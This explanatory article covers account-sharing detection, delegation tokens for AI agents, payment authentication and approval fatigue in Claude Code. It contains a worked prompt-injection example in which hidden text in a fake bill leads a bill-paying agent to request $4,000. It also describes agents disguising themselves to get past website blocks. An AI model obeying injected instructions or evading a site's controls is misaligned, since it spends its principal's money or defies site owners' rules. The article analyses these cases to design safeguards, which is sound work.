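Suppose a platform checks 100,000 accounts, and the check flags 80 percent of lent accounts and 1 percent of the rest. If 5 percent of the accounts are lent, the check flags 4,000 of the 5,000 lent accounts and 950 of the other 95,000, so 81 percent of the 4,950 flags are correct. If only 0.5 percent are lent, it flags 400 lent accounts and 995 others, so only 29 percent of the 1,395 flags are correct.

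The check is equally accurate in both cases, which differ in how common account lending is. Platforms do not know that rate with any confidence, so a company that removes every flagged courier could be right about four in five of them or wrong about more than two in three.

Human review makes a removal more likely to be correct. If reviewers uphold 95 percent of the correct flags and clear 90 percent of the wrong ones, then in the second case the platform removes 380 lenders and about 100 honest couriers, so 79 percent of removals are correct. But the platform has to pay for 1,395 reviews, and the 995 honest couriers may be unable to work while they wait.

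More frequent checks also produce more errors. If the platform repeated this check every week and the errors fell at random, about 41 percent of honest couriers would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. If the errors instead kept falling on the same couriers, fewer would be affected, but some would be locked out repeatedly.

### Lockouts, uneven errors and privacy

Face recognition may work less well on some groups, so its errors can be concentrated among them. NIST's 1-in-10,000 limit on false matches applies to every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone. But wrongful lockouts come from false non-matches, for which NIST only recommends an overall limit of 5 percent. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1 percent of most couriers but 11 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of the workforce. The overall rate is 2 percent, well under the limit, but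 more than half of the wrongful rejections are in that group.

A company that publishes only its overall rate could not show whether this is happening. DoorDash did not immediately respond when Restaurant Dive asked about possible algorithmic bias and how the company would choose workers for extra checks. In Britain, Uber Eats settled a driver's discrimination claim over facial recognition, according to a headline in Personnel Today, but a settlement does not establish whether the software was biased.

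A lockout can cost a courier a week's income. Simitrio Felix told THE CITY, a New York news site, that DoorDash locked him out after he sent in documents for a routine identity procedure, and withheld the $1,200 he had earned that week. His case involved tax and contact details rather than a selfie, but a courier who fails a face match is in the same position. *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (ABC7 Chicago, June 2026) reported that several drivers who said Uber had wrongly removed them were reinstated after seeking the station's help. Those removals may have had causes other than a failed face match, but drivers should be able to rely on an appeal process without a television station's help.

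The companies reply that people, not just software, make the final decision. Uber says it tells removed drivers the reason, lets them upload evidence and has a "real person" evaluate every appeal. In *An Update on Our Work to Build Trust on Our Platform*, DoorDash also promises a careful review of each appeal. Dobler (2026) reports in *Amazon, Uber und Instacart klagen gegen New Yorks Schutz vor grundlosen Kontosperren* that the three companies are challenging in court a law New York has passed to protect workers from groundless account suspensions.

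Some couriers object to face recognition. NIST requires services that use biometrics for authentication to offer an alternative. Deliveroo lets riders in Belgium ask for an employee to compare the photos instead, according to *Selfie checks to keep your account secure*. This avoids face recognition software, but Deliveroo still collects the selfie.

A broader objection to device and behavioral monitoring is that it records people who have done nothing to prompt a check. NIST acknowledges that most of these signals affect privacy and requires a privacy risk assessment. The data can also be put to a second use. Under a 2025 agreement, the British government gives delivery companies the locations of hotels that house asylum seekers, and the companies look for accounts that people there may be borrowing. A researcher quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* objects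 that this entangles immigration enforcement with the algorithms that manage couriers' work. These checks could also wrongly flag couriers who wait near a hotel because its guests order food.

### How long lending lasts between random checks

Suppose checks happen at random, once every T days on average, and each one catches a lent account with probability d. The lending then lasts T/d days on average before a check catches it.

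| Average gap between checks | Each check catches 80% | Each check catches 10% | Each check catches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37.5 days | 300 days | 3,000 days |
| 7 days | 8.75 days | 70 days | 700 days |
| 1 day | 1.25 days | 10 days | 100 days |

These are averages, and some accounts last much longer. The share still in use after t days is e^(−dt/T). With monthly checks that catch 80 percent of lent accounts, about 45 percent are still in use after 30 days and 9 percent after 90.

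A fixed schedule would catch lenders who ignored it sooner than random checks would. If checks came exactly every 30 days and handovers happened at random times, the lending would last 22.5 days on average, because the next check would be an average of 15 days away when the account changed hands. But a holder who knows the schedule can lend the account just after one check and take it back before the next. Uber and DoorDash presumably both choose random timing to prevent this, accepting somewhat slower detection in return.

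Frequent checks can make renting out accounts unprofitable. One Facebook seller asked $115 for 30 days. At that rate, an account that lasts 37.5 days brings in about $144, while one that lasts 1.25 days brings in less than $5. A renter who expects to lose the account tomorrow will not pay for a month in advance unless the holder agrees to stay available for the selfies.

### Holders who stay reachable

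A holder who lends out an account but stays available can pass checks by relay, and fails no more often than an honest holder. If both fail 1 percent of checks, the right-hand column of the table shows only how long it takes a lender to fail a selfie check by chance.

An overall detection rate can hide how rarely a check catches these lenders. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 lent accounts in the earlier example belong to people the borrower cannot reach, and the other 1,000 to relatives who will always help. If the check catches 99 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, it catches 3,970 accounts, or 79 percent. Suppose the platform removes those accounts, reinstates the honest couriers it flagged and checks everyone again, and nobody starts lending between rounds. The second round catches about 50 of the 1,030 remaining lent accounts, or 5 percent. The third catches about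 1 percent of those left, and only about 10 of the 960 accounts it flags are actually lent.

The platform would see its failures drop from 4,920 to about 1,000 and then level off. It could easily conclude that it had nearly eliminated lending, although almost all the reachable lenders would remain. This group may also be large. Sean McNee of the internet security company DomainTools told Money that account sharing is most common among family members, though he gave no figures.

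Deliveroo's Belgian rules leave the same gap when a rider lets a substitute use the account, which they allow. The rider must still take the selfie "to prove you still have control of the account," but can do it later if the substitute is riding when the request arrives. The rider could pass the check at home while someone else decides which orders to accept. Deliveroo is introducing separate accounts for substitutes, with their own selfie checks, which should make it clearer who is riding.

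Relay can leave signs in the data recorded around the selfie. Suppose the selfie comes from one phone at the holder's home, and four minutes later a different phone accepts an order five miles away. A single courier would have had to travel at 75 miles per hour, which is impossible on a bicycle. If this happens after many checks, the platform has good reason to think that one person is passing the checks and another is doing the work. Switching phones alone is weaker evidence, even when it happens often, because an honest courier who uses one phone for selfies and another for maps will switch at every check.

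A borrower who has only one phone must take it to the account holder for each selfie. The record may then show detours to the same address shortly before each passed check, and longer delays between request and selfie than other couriers need. A check immediately after a delivery makes the detour easier to notice and takes up the borrower's working time. A long delay is weaker evidence that the account is being borrowed if the platform lets couriers postpone the selfie, as Deliveroo does in Belgium.

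Customers who see the courier can report that the wrong person came, even if a relayed selfie passed the platform's check. CBS News reports that California requires food delivery apps to show customers the driver's first name and photo. One customer, Charles Bledsoe, was expecting a woman when a man arrived and, he says, tried to force his way in. A customer's report can prompt the platform to compare the time and place of that delivery with the account holder's last selfie. But many customers never see the courier, and if the holder rides along in the passenger seat, the phone, the location and the selfies will all look normal.

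## Recording who has been given authority to act

A service can let an account holder authorize a second person to use the account, whereas the checks described so far try to detect such a person. The retired mother's bank could give her son his own login to her account and record his payment to the timber merchant as made by "son, acting for mother". He would no longer need her phone or her face. Karp recommends something similar instead of banning delegation, and people used the method on paper long before computers.

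### Mandates, mailboxes and access tokens

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them. The delegate signs their own name and adds whom they are signing for. Banks offer a simpler version, often called a third-party mandate. The customer fills in a form naming someone who may run the account, and the bank checks that person's identity too. The bank can then issue that person a separate card or login.

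In office email, a permission setting can determine whether recipients see that an assistant sent a manager's message. In Microsoft Outlook, messages show both names if the assistant has permission to "send on behalf" of the manager, but only the manager's name if the assistant has permission to "send as" the manager. The manager has agreed to the arrangement in both cases.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used internet standard, does the same for software. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that needs to read a traveler's itinerary from an airline. In a typical setup, the calendar sends her to the airline's own site, where she logs in and agrees to the request. The airline then gives the calendar an access token, which it uses to retrieve the itinerary without ever seeing her password. The token can allow reading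 but not booking, and she can cancel it without affecting anything else that uses her account. The token also works while she is offline, which was a key requirement when OAuth was designed.

However, many access tokens work for whoever has them. NIST's 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key so that a thief who copies a token can't use it. The post also reports that people now commonly skip tokens and share their own passwords with AI agents.

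### Three tokens for an AI agent

South and colleagues want a service to be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. Their design uses OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets one company (the OpenID provider) vouch for a user's identity to others, as Google does when someone uses a "Sign in with Google" button.

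The user first logs in to the provider, which issues an ID token with information about her. She then registers her agent, which gets its own ID token with a unique identifier and can list the agent's limitations. Finally, she signs a delegation token. It contains the limits on what the agent may do, a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of the other two tokens, and an expiry date or an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.

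Suppose the mother wants an agent to pay her household bills. Her delegation token might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Holder | Customer 20417 (the mother), with the hash of her ID token |
| Agent | "billpay-7," with the hash of its ID token |
| Scope | Pay the electricity, gas and water companies from her checking account; no new payees and no further delegation |
| Spending limit | $300 per payment and $600 per calendar month |
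| Expiry | June 30, 2027, unless she revokes it sooner |
| Signature | The mother's, made with a key on her phone |

On January 14, the agent asks the bank to pay the electricity company $140. It has already paid out $210 that month. The bank confirms with the provider that both ID tokens are genuine and checks that their hashes match the ones in the delegation token. It then checks the mother's signature, the expiry date and whether she has revoked the token. The electricity company is on the list, $140 is below the limit for one payment, and the month's total would be $350, so the bank pays. It logs the payment as "billpay-7, acting for customer 20417."

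A week later, a fake bill arrives by email with hidden text instructing the agent to send $4,000 to a new supplier. The agent follows the instruction and requests the payment. All the tokens and signatures are still valid, but the bank refuses because the supplier is not on the list and the amount is too high.

South and colleagues recommend machine-readable limits because a service can enforce them even when someone has tricked the agent. Ordinary-language instructions are easier to write but too ambiguous to rely on. As a compromise, a user could describe the limits in her own words, have an AI model translate them into rules, and approve the result. South and colleagues concede that she might miss an error, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing rules that are too permissive.

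With this design, users might also have to sign in separately at every service their agent visits, and the OpenID provider could see which services it visits. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that users keep themselves, would be more private. But South and colleagues expect developers would need extra work to replicate functions that OpenID Connect already handles, such as revocation.

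### Signing with a face

A signature made with a key on a phone shows that someone could unlock the phone. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes BIND, a system meant to involve the person more directly. The user presents her face each time she delegates a task, and the software mixes the result into the token.

The software turns the face image into a string of bits. It encrypts the agent's identifier and the limits on the agent's authority, then encodes the result as a second string with redundancy, so that a computer can repair a limited number of errors. It then combines the two strings with an exclusive-or, which gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the face bits are 1011 and the encoded bits are 0110, the token contains 1101.

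When the agent wants to act, an identity provider combines the token with the face bits it stored when the user enrolled. No two images of a face are identical, so the stored bits might be 1010. Combining them with the token, 1101, gives 0111, which is the encoded string with one wrong bit, and error correction restores 0110. A stranger's face would produce too many errors to correct. Real strings are much longer. In practice, a 1,024-bit message becomes a 3,072-bit string, and the system tolerates errors in roughly 14 percent of those bits, or 430.

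In the best reported test, BIND accepted the right person 96 percent of the time and never accepted the wrong one. On another dataset, the same face-recognition model accepted the right person 89 percent of the time. The first test probably involved only about 500 comparisons, since all of the error rates for that dataset are multiples of 0.2 percent. Finding no false matches in 500 comparisons is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6 percent, which is 60 times NIST's limit for face recognition at login.

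Benjamin and colleagues tested only existing collections of face images, so their results don't show whether someone could create a token by holding up a photograph. They leave a full security analysis to future work. If an agent passes part of a task to a second agent, the second agent has to ask the user for another scan. For this reason, the researchers suggest requiring scans only for critical tasks.

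The token is described as proof of "human control." Like any face scan, it can show that the user was present and perhaps that she agreed, but not who chose the agent or wrote its instructions.

### Permission that has since changed

A token can be genuine even though the permission behind it no longer applies. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes an agent permitted to buy one item. It delegates the task to two other agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. A single agent can also buy two if it retries an order that timed out, since the first order may have gone through.

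The mother's token has this weakness too. It sets a limit of $600 a month, but the amount spent so far is in the bank's records. If the agent could also pay from a card at another company, that company would have to know about the bank's payments to enforce the limit. Revoking the token blocks the next request but can't recall a payment the bank has already sent.

Restrictions can also get lost as one system passes them to another. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server would accept the credential if the agent wrote to Bob, because the server never received the restriction to Alice. An investigator therefore needs a copy of what the user approved as well as the credential that the service accepted.

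In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks authority again immediately before each payment. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products. Their system, the Authority Protocol, covers payments by both people and agents, and starts from an organization's own record of who may do what.

In their example, a company lets its finance director, Jane, approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver required above $25,000. Jane authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-computing vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When the agent proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, the system computes a hash of the exact payment, including the amount and destination. It checks that Jane's authorization and the company's rules still allow the payment, and sets aside $3,800 of the monthly limit. It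 then issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. Before sending the payment, the payment software recomputes the hash. If someone has changed the destination account, the hashes differ and the software blocks the payment.

Reserving the money for each request solves the problem of the two buyers. If the agent makes two $4,000 requests at once with $5,000 left for the month, the first to reserve its $4,000 goes through and the other fails. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor is outside the agent's authority, so Jane and a second approver have to authorize it. Their approval covers that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits.

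Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of speed, security or error rates. For low-risk payments, the protocol can check a recent copy of the authority records instead of the live records, so a payment might still go through shortly after Jane revokes the agent's authority.

### Payment mandates

Merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely tell one another what a customer asked an agent to buy. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

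Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the customer's request in signed documents called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, explains that a checkout mandate covers what the customer wants to buy and a payment mandate covers how she wants to pay. Both start as "open" mandates containing her conditions and become "closed" when the order is final and has an exact price.

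Suppose the mother asks an agent to buy a two-liter kettle for less than $60 when one goes on sale. The open mandates record the size, the price limit and her card. Three days later, the agent finds one for $48, and the closed mandates record that order and amount. She can approve the final order herself if she is at her computer; otherwise, the agent can complete it within her conditions. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, from April 2026, announced a new version of AP2 that supports purchases without the customer present.

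Keeping both versions helps distinguish an agent that exceeded its instructions from a customer who regrets a purchase. If the kettle cost $90, comparing the mandates would show that the agent broke a condition. But the comparison can only reveal violations of written conditions. If the mother asked for "a nice kettle" and hates the one that arrives, comparing the mandates won't settle who is right.

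Mastercard developed a companion system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. It ties the customer's instructions to a cryptographic key, often one protected by her device. It can also show the merchant and the card issuer different parts of the record to protect her privacy. The FIDO Alliance is using both companies' contributions as a starting point for a shared standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on the standard.

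Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead authenticates agents to merchants, so that a shop can tell which agent it is dealing with. A shop may need this as well as a mandate, because a well-known agent can exceed its instructions, and an impostor can present someone else's mandate. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also working on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. McConvey (2026) says in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the protocol aims to simplify agents' payments while keeping strong safeguards.

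Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). So Visa's agent payments have passed the prototype stage, but the partner count doesn't show how many purchases agents make or how many of those purchases include a record of the customer's instructions. Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

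### Standards in progress

In February 2026, NIST asked for advice on applying existing identity standards to software agents, in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice that also mentions a planned demonstration project. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity center.)

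The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, approved two working drafts in June. One concerns what a system should do when it can't authorize an action yet, for example because someone still has to approve it. The other covers agents' use of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. The foundation also has a discussion group on AI and identity, which leaves writing protocols to other groups, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*.

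Others are trying to reuse existing systems. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a draft submitted for discussion at an internet standards body, combines existing mechanisms so that delegation can be audited without a new kind of token. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) proposes linking a company's agents to the identifier the company already uses in financial reporting. Kech heads the foundation that runs the identifier system. In a hackathon prototype, customers could check during a call whether a voice agent belonged to the company it named.

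| System | What it records | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Which app has access, and to what | Widely deployed |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | The user, the agent and the agent's limits | Proposed |
| BIND | The same, tied to a face scan | Tested on collections of face images |
| Authority Protocol | Authority for one exact payment | Described by its developer, without test results |
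| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The customer's conditions and the final order | Published; the FIDO Alliance is developing a standard from them |
| Visa's agent payments | The agent's identity, through the Trusted Agent Protocol | In production with partners, though the number using this protocol is unclear |
| EMVCo's framework | What the customer authorized | In development |
| NIST's agent identity project | Not yet decided | Planning and comments |
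| OpenID Foundation's drafts | Requests for approval and permission to use tools | Working drafts |

### Who made the grant

A delegation token shows that the holder's credential granted the authority. It is a signed, limited version of the handoff in the "speaks for" theory. If the son has his mother's phone and PIN, he can sign a token that lets his own agent pay timber merchants. The bank would then have a complete chain of valid signatures from each payment to his mother, who may know nothing about the agent.

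A face scan would force him to involve her, but she might agree as a favor, or because she depends on him and is afraid to refuse. The signatures would be identical either way. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't eliminate coercion, collusion or the deception of someone with proper authority.

The token makes an investigation more manageable. If an agent takes 600 actions a day for 30 days, an investigator who doubts that the holder authorized them would have 18,000 actions to ask her about. With a token, the investigator can start with the grant and ask where the phone was, who was with her and what she thought she was signing. If the token is broad and lasts a year, a great deal depends on what happened in those few minutes. Narrow tokens that expire quickly limit the damage from any one bad grant, but they require more grants, and people pay less attention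 to each.

Someone else can also use a delegate's credential. If the son has his own login and leaves his computer unlocked, the clerk can make a payment that is logged as "son, acting for mother." For an AI agent, the equivalent question is who can change its instructions. South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, but the summary's accuracy would depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it.

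### Who registers a delegate

Records of delegation cover only the people who choose to disclose it. Minh Vong could not have registered John Doe as his delegate without revealing the fraud, and a money launderer has no reason to register a delegate either.

Registration by honest people can still help a service find criminals who operate other people's accounts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts, of which honest helpers operate 80, criminals operate 20, and the account holders operate the other 900. The bank's monitoring flags 80 percent of the accounts that helpers or criminals operate and 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 89 accounts, and criminals operate 16 of them, or 18 percent. If 60 of the helpers register and the bank stops flagging their accounts, the number of flagged accounts falls to 41, and the same 16 make up 39 percent.

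That improvement depends on criminals not registering as delegates. A launderer could have a money mule register him as a nephew who helps with the bills, and the bank would then expect him to use the account. The bank can make this harder by checking the delegate's identity, setting a low spending limit and continuing to monitor the account's activity.

Honest people have several reasons to register a delegate. The son could log in without calling his mother for a code, and a new phone or an unfamiliar location would not lock her out of her account. She could also remove his access without changing her own PIN.

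A recorded limit may also protect her legally. South and colleagues explain that under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what others reasonably believed her delegate could do, even if she never allowed it. A merchant who has seen a $300 limit would find it hard to argue that the agent seemed free to spend $4,000. But her signature would also make it harder for her to disown a $250 payment. Who pays for an agent's mistake depends on more than the token.

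People have a reason not to register when it costs money or leads to a refusal. An office that shares one login because its supplier charges per user would pay more if it named everyone. A courier's substitute who lacks the right to work has more to lose, since registration exposed the ones Deliveroo caught.

Websites that ban AI agents create a similar problem. Many list the automated visitors they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, which has no legal force of its own. An agent that identifies itself may be turned away, while one that uses its owner's browser and password looks like a customer. If a shop blocks every declared agent but detects only 5 percent of the disguised ones, an agent can get in only by disguising itself, which works 95 percent of the time.

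South and colleagues suggest that websites use the same file to direct agents to a separate entrance to present their credentials. A site could then block programs that copy its pages in bulk while still serving an agent that has a customer's permission to shop. The entrance would have to be at least as convenient as the customer's own login. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path."

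## Asking the verified person to confirm each action

The narrowest grant of authority covers a single action. The retired mother could approve each bill just before the agent pays it, instead of signing a delegation token that lets the agent pay her bills until June. European banks have had to ask customers for similar approval for many online payments since 2020. They also report the fraud that still occurs, so this remedy has a longer public record than most.

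### Tying a confirmation to one payment

A confirmation of one payment should not work for any other. A plain one-time code doesn't meet this requirement because it isn't tied to a particular payment. Suppose the bank texts the mother a six-digit code and she types it into a fake copy of the bank's website. The criminals who run the fake site can then enter the code on the real one to approve a payment of their own.

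European Union law deals with this through a requirement called dynamic linking. It is part of the rules on strong customer authentication, under which a bank asks for two different kinds of factor, such as a phone and a PIN. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), a joint publication of the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, explains that the code for a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. The bank shows the payer both, and in a typical design her phone then computes

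code = f(secret key, amount, payee's account, one-time number)

Here f is a cryptographic function whose output changes unpredictably when any input changes. The bank, which also has the key, repeats the calculation for the payment it is about to send. If someone has changed $140 to $1,400, or replaced the electricity company's account with another, the two codes will almost certainly differ and the bank will refuse the payment. With a six-digit code, the chance that the old code matches the altered payment is one in a million. The one-time number prevents anyone from submitting the same approved payment twice.

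The link protects only the details used to compute the code. If the mother reads a name on the screen but the code covers only the account number, a criminal can put the electricity company's name next to his own account number. Since October 2025, EU rules have therefore required euro-area banks to check that the payee's name matches the account.

The payer also has to understand what she is confirming. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, criminals often talk customers into revealing one-time codes, then use the codes to add the customers' cards to digital wallets, the payment apps on a phone. By confirming that one action, the customer lets the criminal make many purchases.

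### What the screen shows and what the device signs

Dynamic linking ensures that the bank makes the payment the phone's code was computed for, but it doesn't ensure that the mother saw that payment on her screen. Suppose malware controls her screen and displays "$140 to the electricity company" while passing "$4,000 to account 7731" to the part of the phone that computes the code. When she enters her PIN, the code is correct for the $4,000 payment, so the bank finds nothing wrong.

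The usual defense is a trusted display, a screen that ordinary software on the device cannot alter. For example, a bank can issue a small card reader with its own screen and keypad that shows the amount and account before it produces a code. Similarly, a phone maker can let a protected part of the processor control the screen while the user decides.

A trusted display works best for actions that fit on a few lines. A person can check a payment by comparing the amount and account number with a bill. A command from an AI coding agent may be 40 lines long, and if the display shows only its hash, the person can't tell what the command would do.

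She also needs to know the correct account details from a reliable source. If a criminal has emailed her a fake invoice, the trusted display will accurately show the criminal's account number, which will match the invoice. UK Finance puts losses to invoice and mandate scams, in which victims pay a real bill to the wrong account, at £41.3 million in 2025.

Criminals rarely seem to alter a payment after the payer has issued it. In the EBA and ECB figures, such changes accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the value of fraudulent credit transfers (payments sent directly from one bank account to another) in each half-year from 2022 to 2024. We would expect this if dynamic linking works, but the figures start after the rules took effect, so they don't show how common this fraud would be without the rules.

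### Which person touched the device

Some security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, have a button that the user must press. A press shows that someone was at the device. If the key also requires a PIN or fingerprint, the press shows that this person could unlock the key.

The web standard behind passkeys, which are logins that use a cryptographic key instead of a password, distinguishes "user presence," such as a touch, from "user verification," such as a PIN. Each signed response reports both, so a bank can accept a touch for viewing a balance but require a PIN for a payment.

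Despite the name, a device can report "user verification" when the account holder is somewhere else.

| What the device asks for | What a valid response shows | Who could supply it for the mother's account |
|---|---|---|
| A touch | Someone was at the device | Anyone who picks it up |
| A PIN | That person knew the PIN | The mother, her son or his clerk |
| A fingerprint compared on the phone | That person's finger was enrolled on the phone | The mother, and her son if he enrolled his own |
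| A face compared with the bank's own record | The mother was almost certainly there | Only the mother, though anyone can ask her to do it |

A bank that wants a specific person's approval needs the last of these. Even then, the bank learns that the mother approved the payment, but not whether someone told her to.

### European fraud rates with and without strong authentication

Payment companies in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) report their payments and known fraud to national authorities every six months. The latest figures from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank cover 2022 to 2024. In 2024, fraud rose 17 percent to €4.2 billion, about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments.

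For card payments within the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, where the authentication rules may not apply, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

Payment companies chose which payments to exempt from strong authentication, so this comparison was not an experiment. They are supposed to exempt less risky payments, which should make the unauthenticated group look safer. But that group also includes remote card payments reported as outside the rules, which had some of the highest fraud rates. The comparison therefore supports strong authentication for cards, but does not show exactly how much fraud it prevents.

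Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among those that had strong authentication. The EBA and ECB attribute this to which transfers get strong authentication. Banks tend to apply it to larger and riskier transfers, while exempt transfers include payments between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, which are poor targets for fraud.

Credit-transfer fraud has also shifted toward manipulation of the payer, in which a criminal persuades someone to make a payment. Manipulation rose from 65 percent of the value of this fraud in 2023 to 74 percent in 2024, and the total grew by 24 percent to €2.5 billion. Fraud by manipulation therefore rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

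In most of these manipulation cases, the account holder could pass any check the bank set, because she wanted the payment to go through. In its announcement of the report, the EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, and that manipulation will require new measures. The two authorities also acknowledge that a payment can be authenticated without being authorized.

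### Payments that victims approve themselves

British banks count these cases as authorized push payment fraud, in which someone tricks the account holder into sending the money herself. They count them separately from unauthorized fraud, in which someone else makes the payment without her permission.

In the first half of 2026, victims of authorized fraud lost £316 million in 138,345 cases, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports UK Finance's figures. Losses were up 22 percent on the same period of 2025 and cases were up 25 percent. Unauthorized losses fell by 2 percent, to £343.5 million. Authorized fraud therefore made up 48 percent of losses, compared with 45 percent in 2025 and 35 percent in 2020. (Banks returned 65 percent of the authorized losses to victims.)

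UK Finance divides authorized fraud into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone legitimate, such as her lawyer, but a criminal tricks her into sending the money elsewhere. In malicious payee fraud, she pays the person she intended to pay, who turns out to be a swindler. This group includes fake investments, fake romances and goods that never arrive.

Redirection losses were about £139 million in 2025, under a quarter of all authorized losses, down from more than half in 2020. Payee name checks and warnings during the payment can help against redirection because they show the victim something unexpected. Malicious payee losses rose by 35 percent, to £437 million. UK Finance observes that people who believe in the payee are likely to go ahead regardless of warnings. A dynamic linking screen gives them no reason to stop, because it shows the amount and payee they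 expect.

Criminals control some payments more than others. An investor who falls for a false prospectus still chooses how much to put in, while someone who gets a call from a fake police officer may type an amount and account number that the caller dictates. Both victims are present and agree to the payment, so the bank's records could look the same even though the caller made the decision in the second case.

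Confirmation in person has the same weakness. UK Finance describes a case from April 2025 in which two vulnerable customers visited a British bank branch because a roofing company wanted another £15,000 from them. The company had called on them uninvited, and they had already paid it £16,000 for work on their gutters, with payments made through a chip-and-PIN machine. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both occupants on suspicion of fraud.

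The right customers were at the counter with the right PIN, so a better identity check would not have revealed the van. The staff member was following the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to spot signs that a criminal may have targeted a customer. In 2025 it led to 12,034 emergency calls and stopped £58.8 million from being stolen. When a customer approves a payment on her phone at home, no staff member is there to notice who is with her.

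How people confirm a payment may still make some difference. Open Banking (2026) monitors British payments that customers start through another company's app or website. It reports less fraud when customers approve the payment in their bank's app than in a browser. But fraud is growing faster in apps, and people who use a browser may differ in other ways. Authorized fraud accounts for more than two thirds of the reported cases.

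None of these figures include the son's timber payments. If his mother approved each one because he asked her to, she would have nothing to report, and the bank would count them as ordinary payments.

### People who approve without reading

Fraud victims usually know what they are approving, but people who face many requests may not. Recent evidence comes from software developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

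Approving 97 percent of requests does not by itself show carelessness, since a careful reader would do the same if 97 percent of them were sensible. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of requests for single actions, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. However, users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and few people have such preferences about routine actions like listing the files in a folder.

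In an Anthropic experiment, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

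The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like habituation, or responding less to something the more often it appears. Some of the fall may instead be because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check called auto mode. Still, more than 900 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

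The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the tester approved. Adding human review would have stopped only 6 more, an increase of less than one percentage point. The automated check was far better at preventing damage, but it evaluates the command, and its approval is not the account holder's consent. If someone later disputes an action that the check allowed, there may be no record that any person agreed to it.

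Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue." People who tired of approving actions one at a time gave the agent broader authority than a delegation token with a spending limit would have.

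Attackers can exploit the same fatigue with repeated login requests. Someone who has stolen a password tries to log in again and again, and each attempt sends a request to the owner's phone. Suppose the owner has a 3 percent chance of approving each request, by mistake or to make them stop. If the chances are independent, the probability that she approves at least one is 46 percent after 20 requests and 78 percent after 50.

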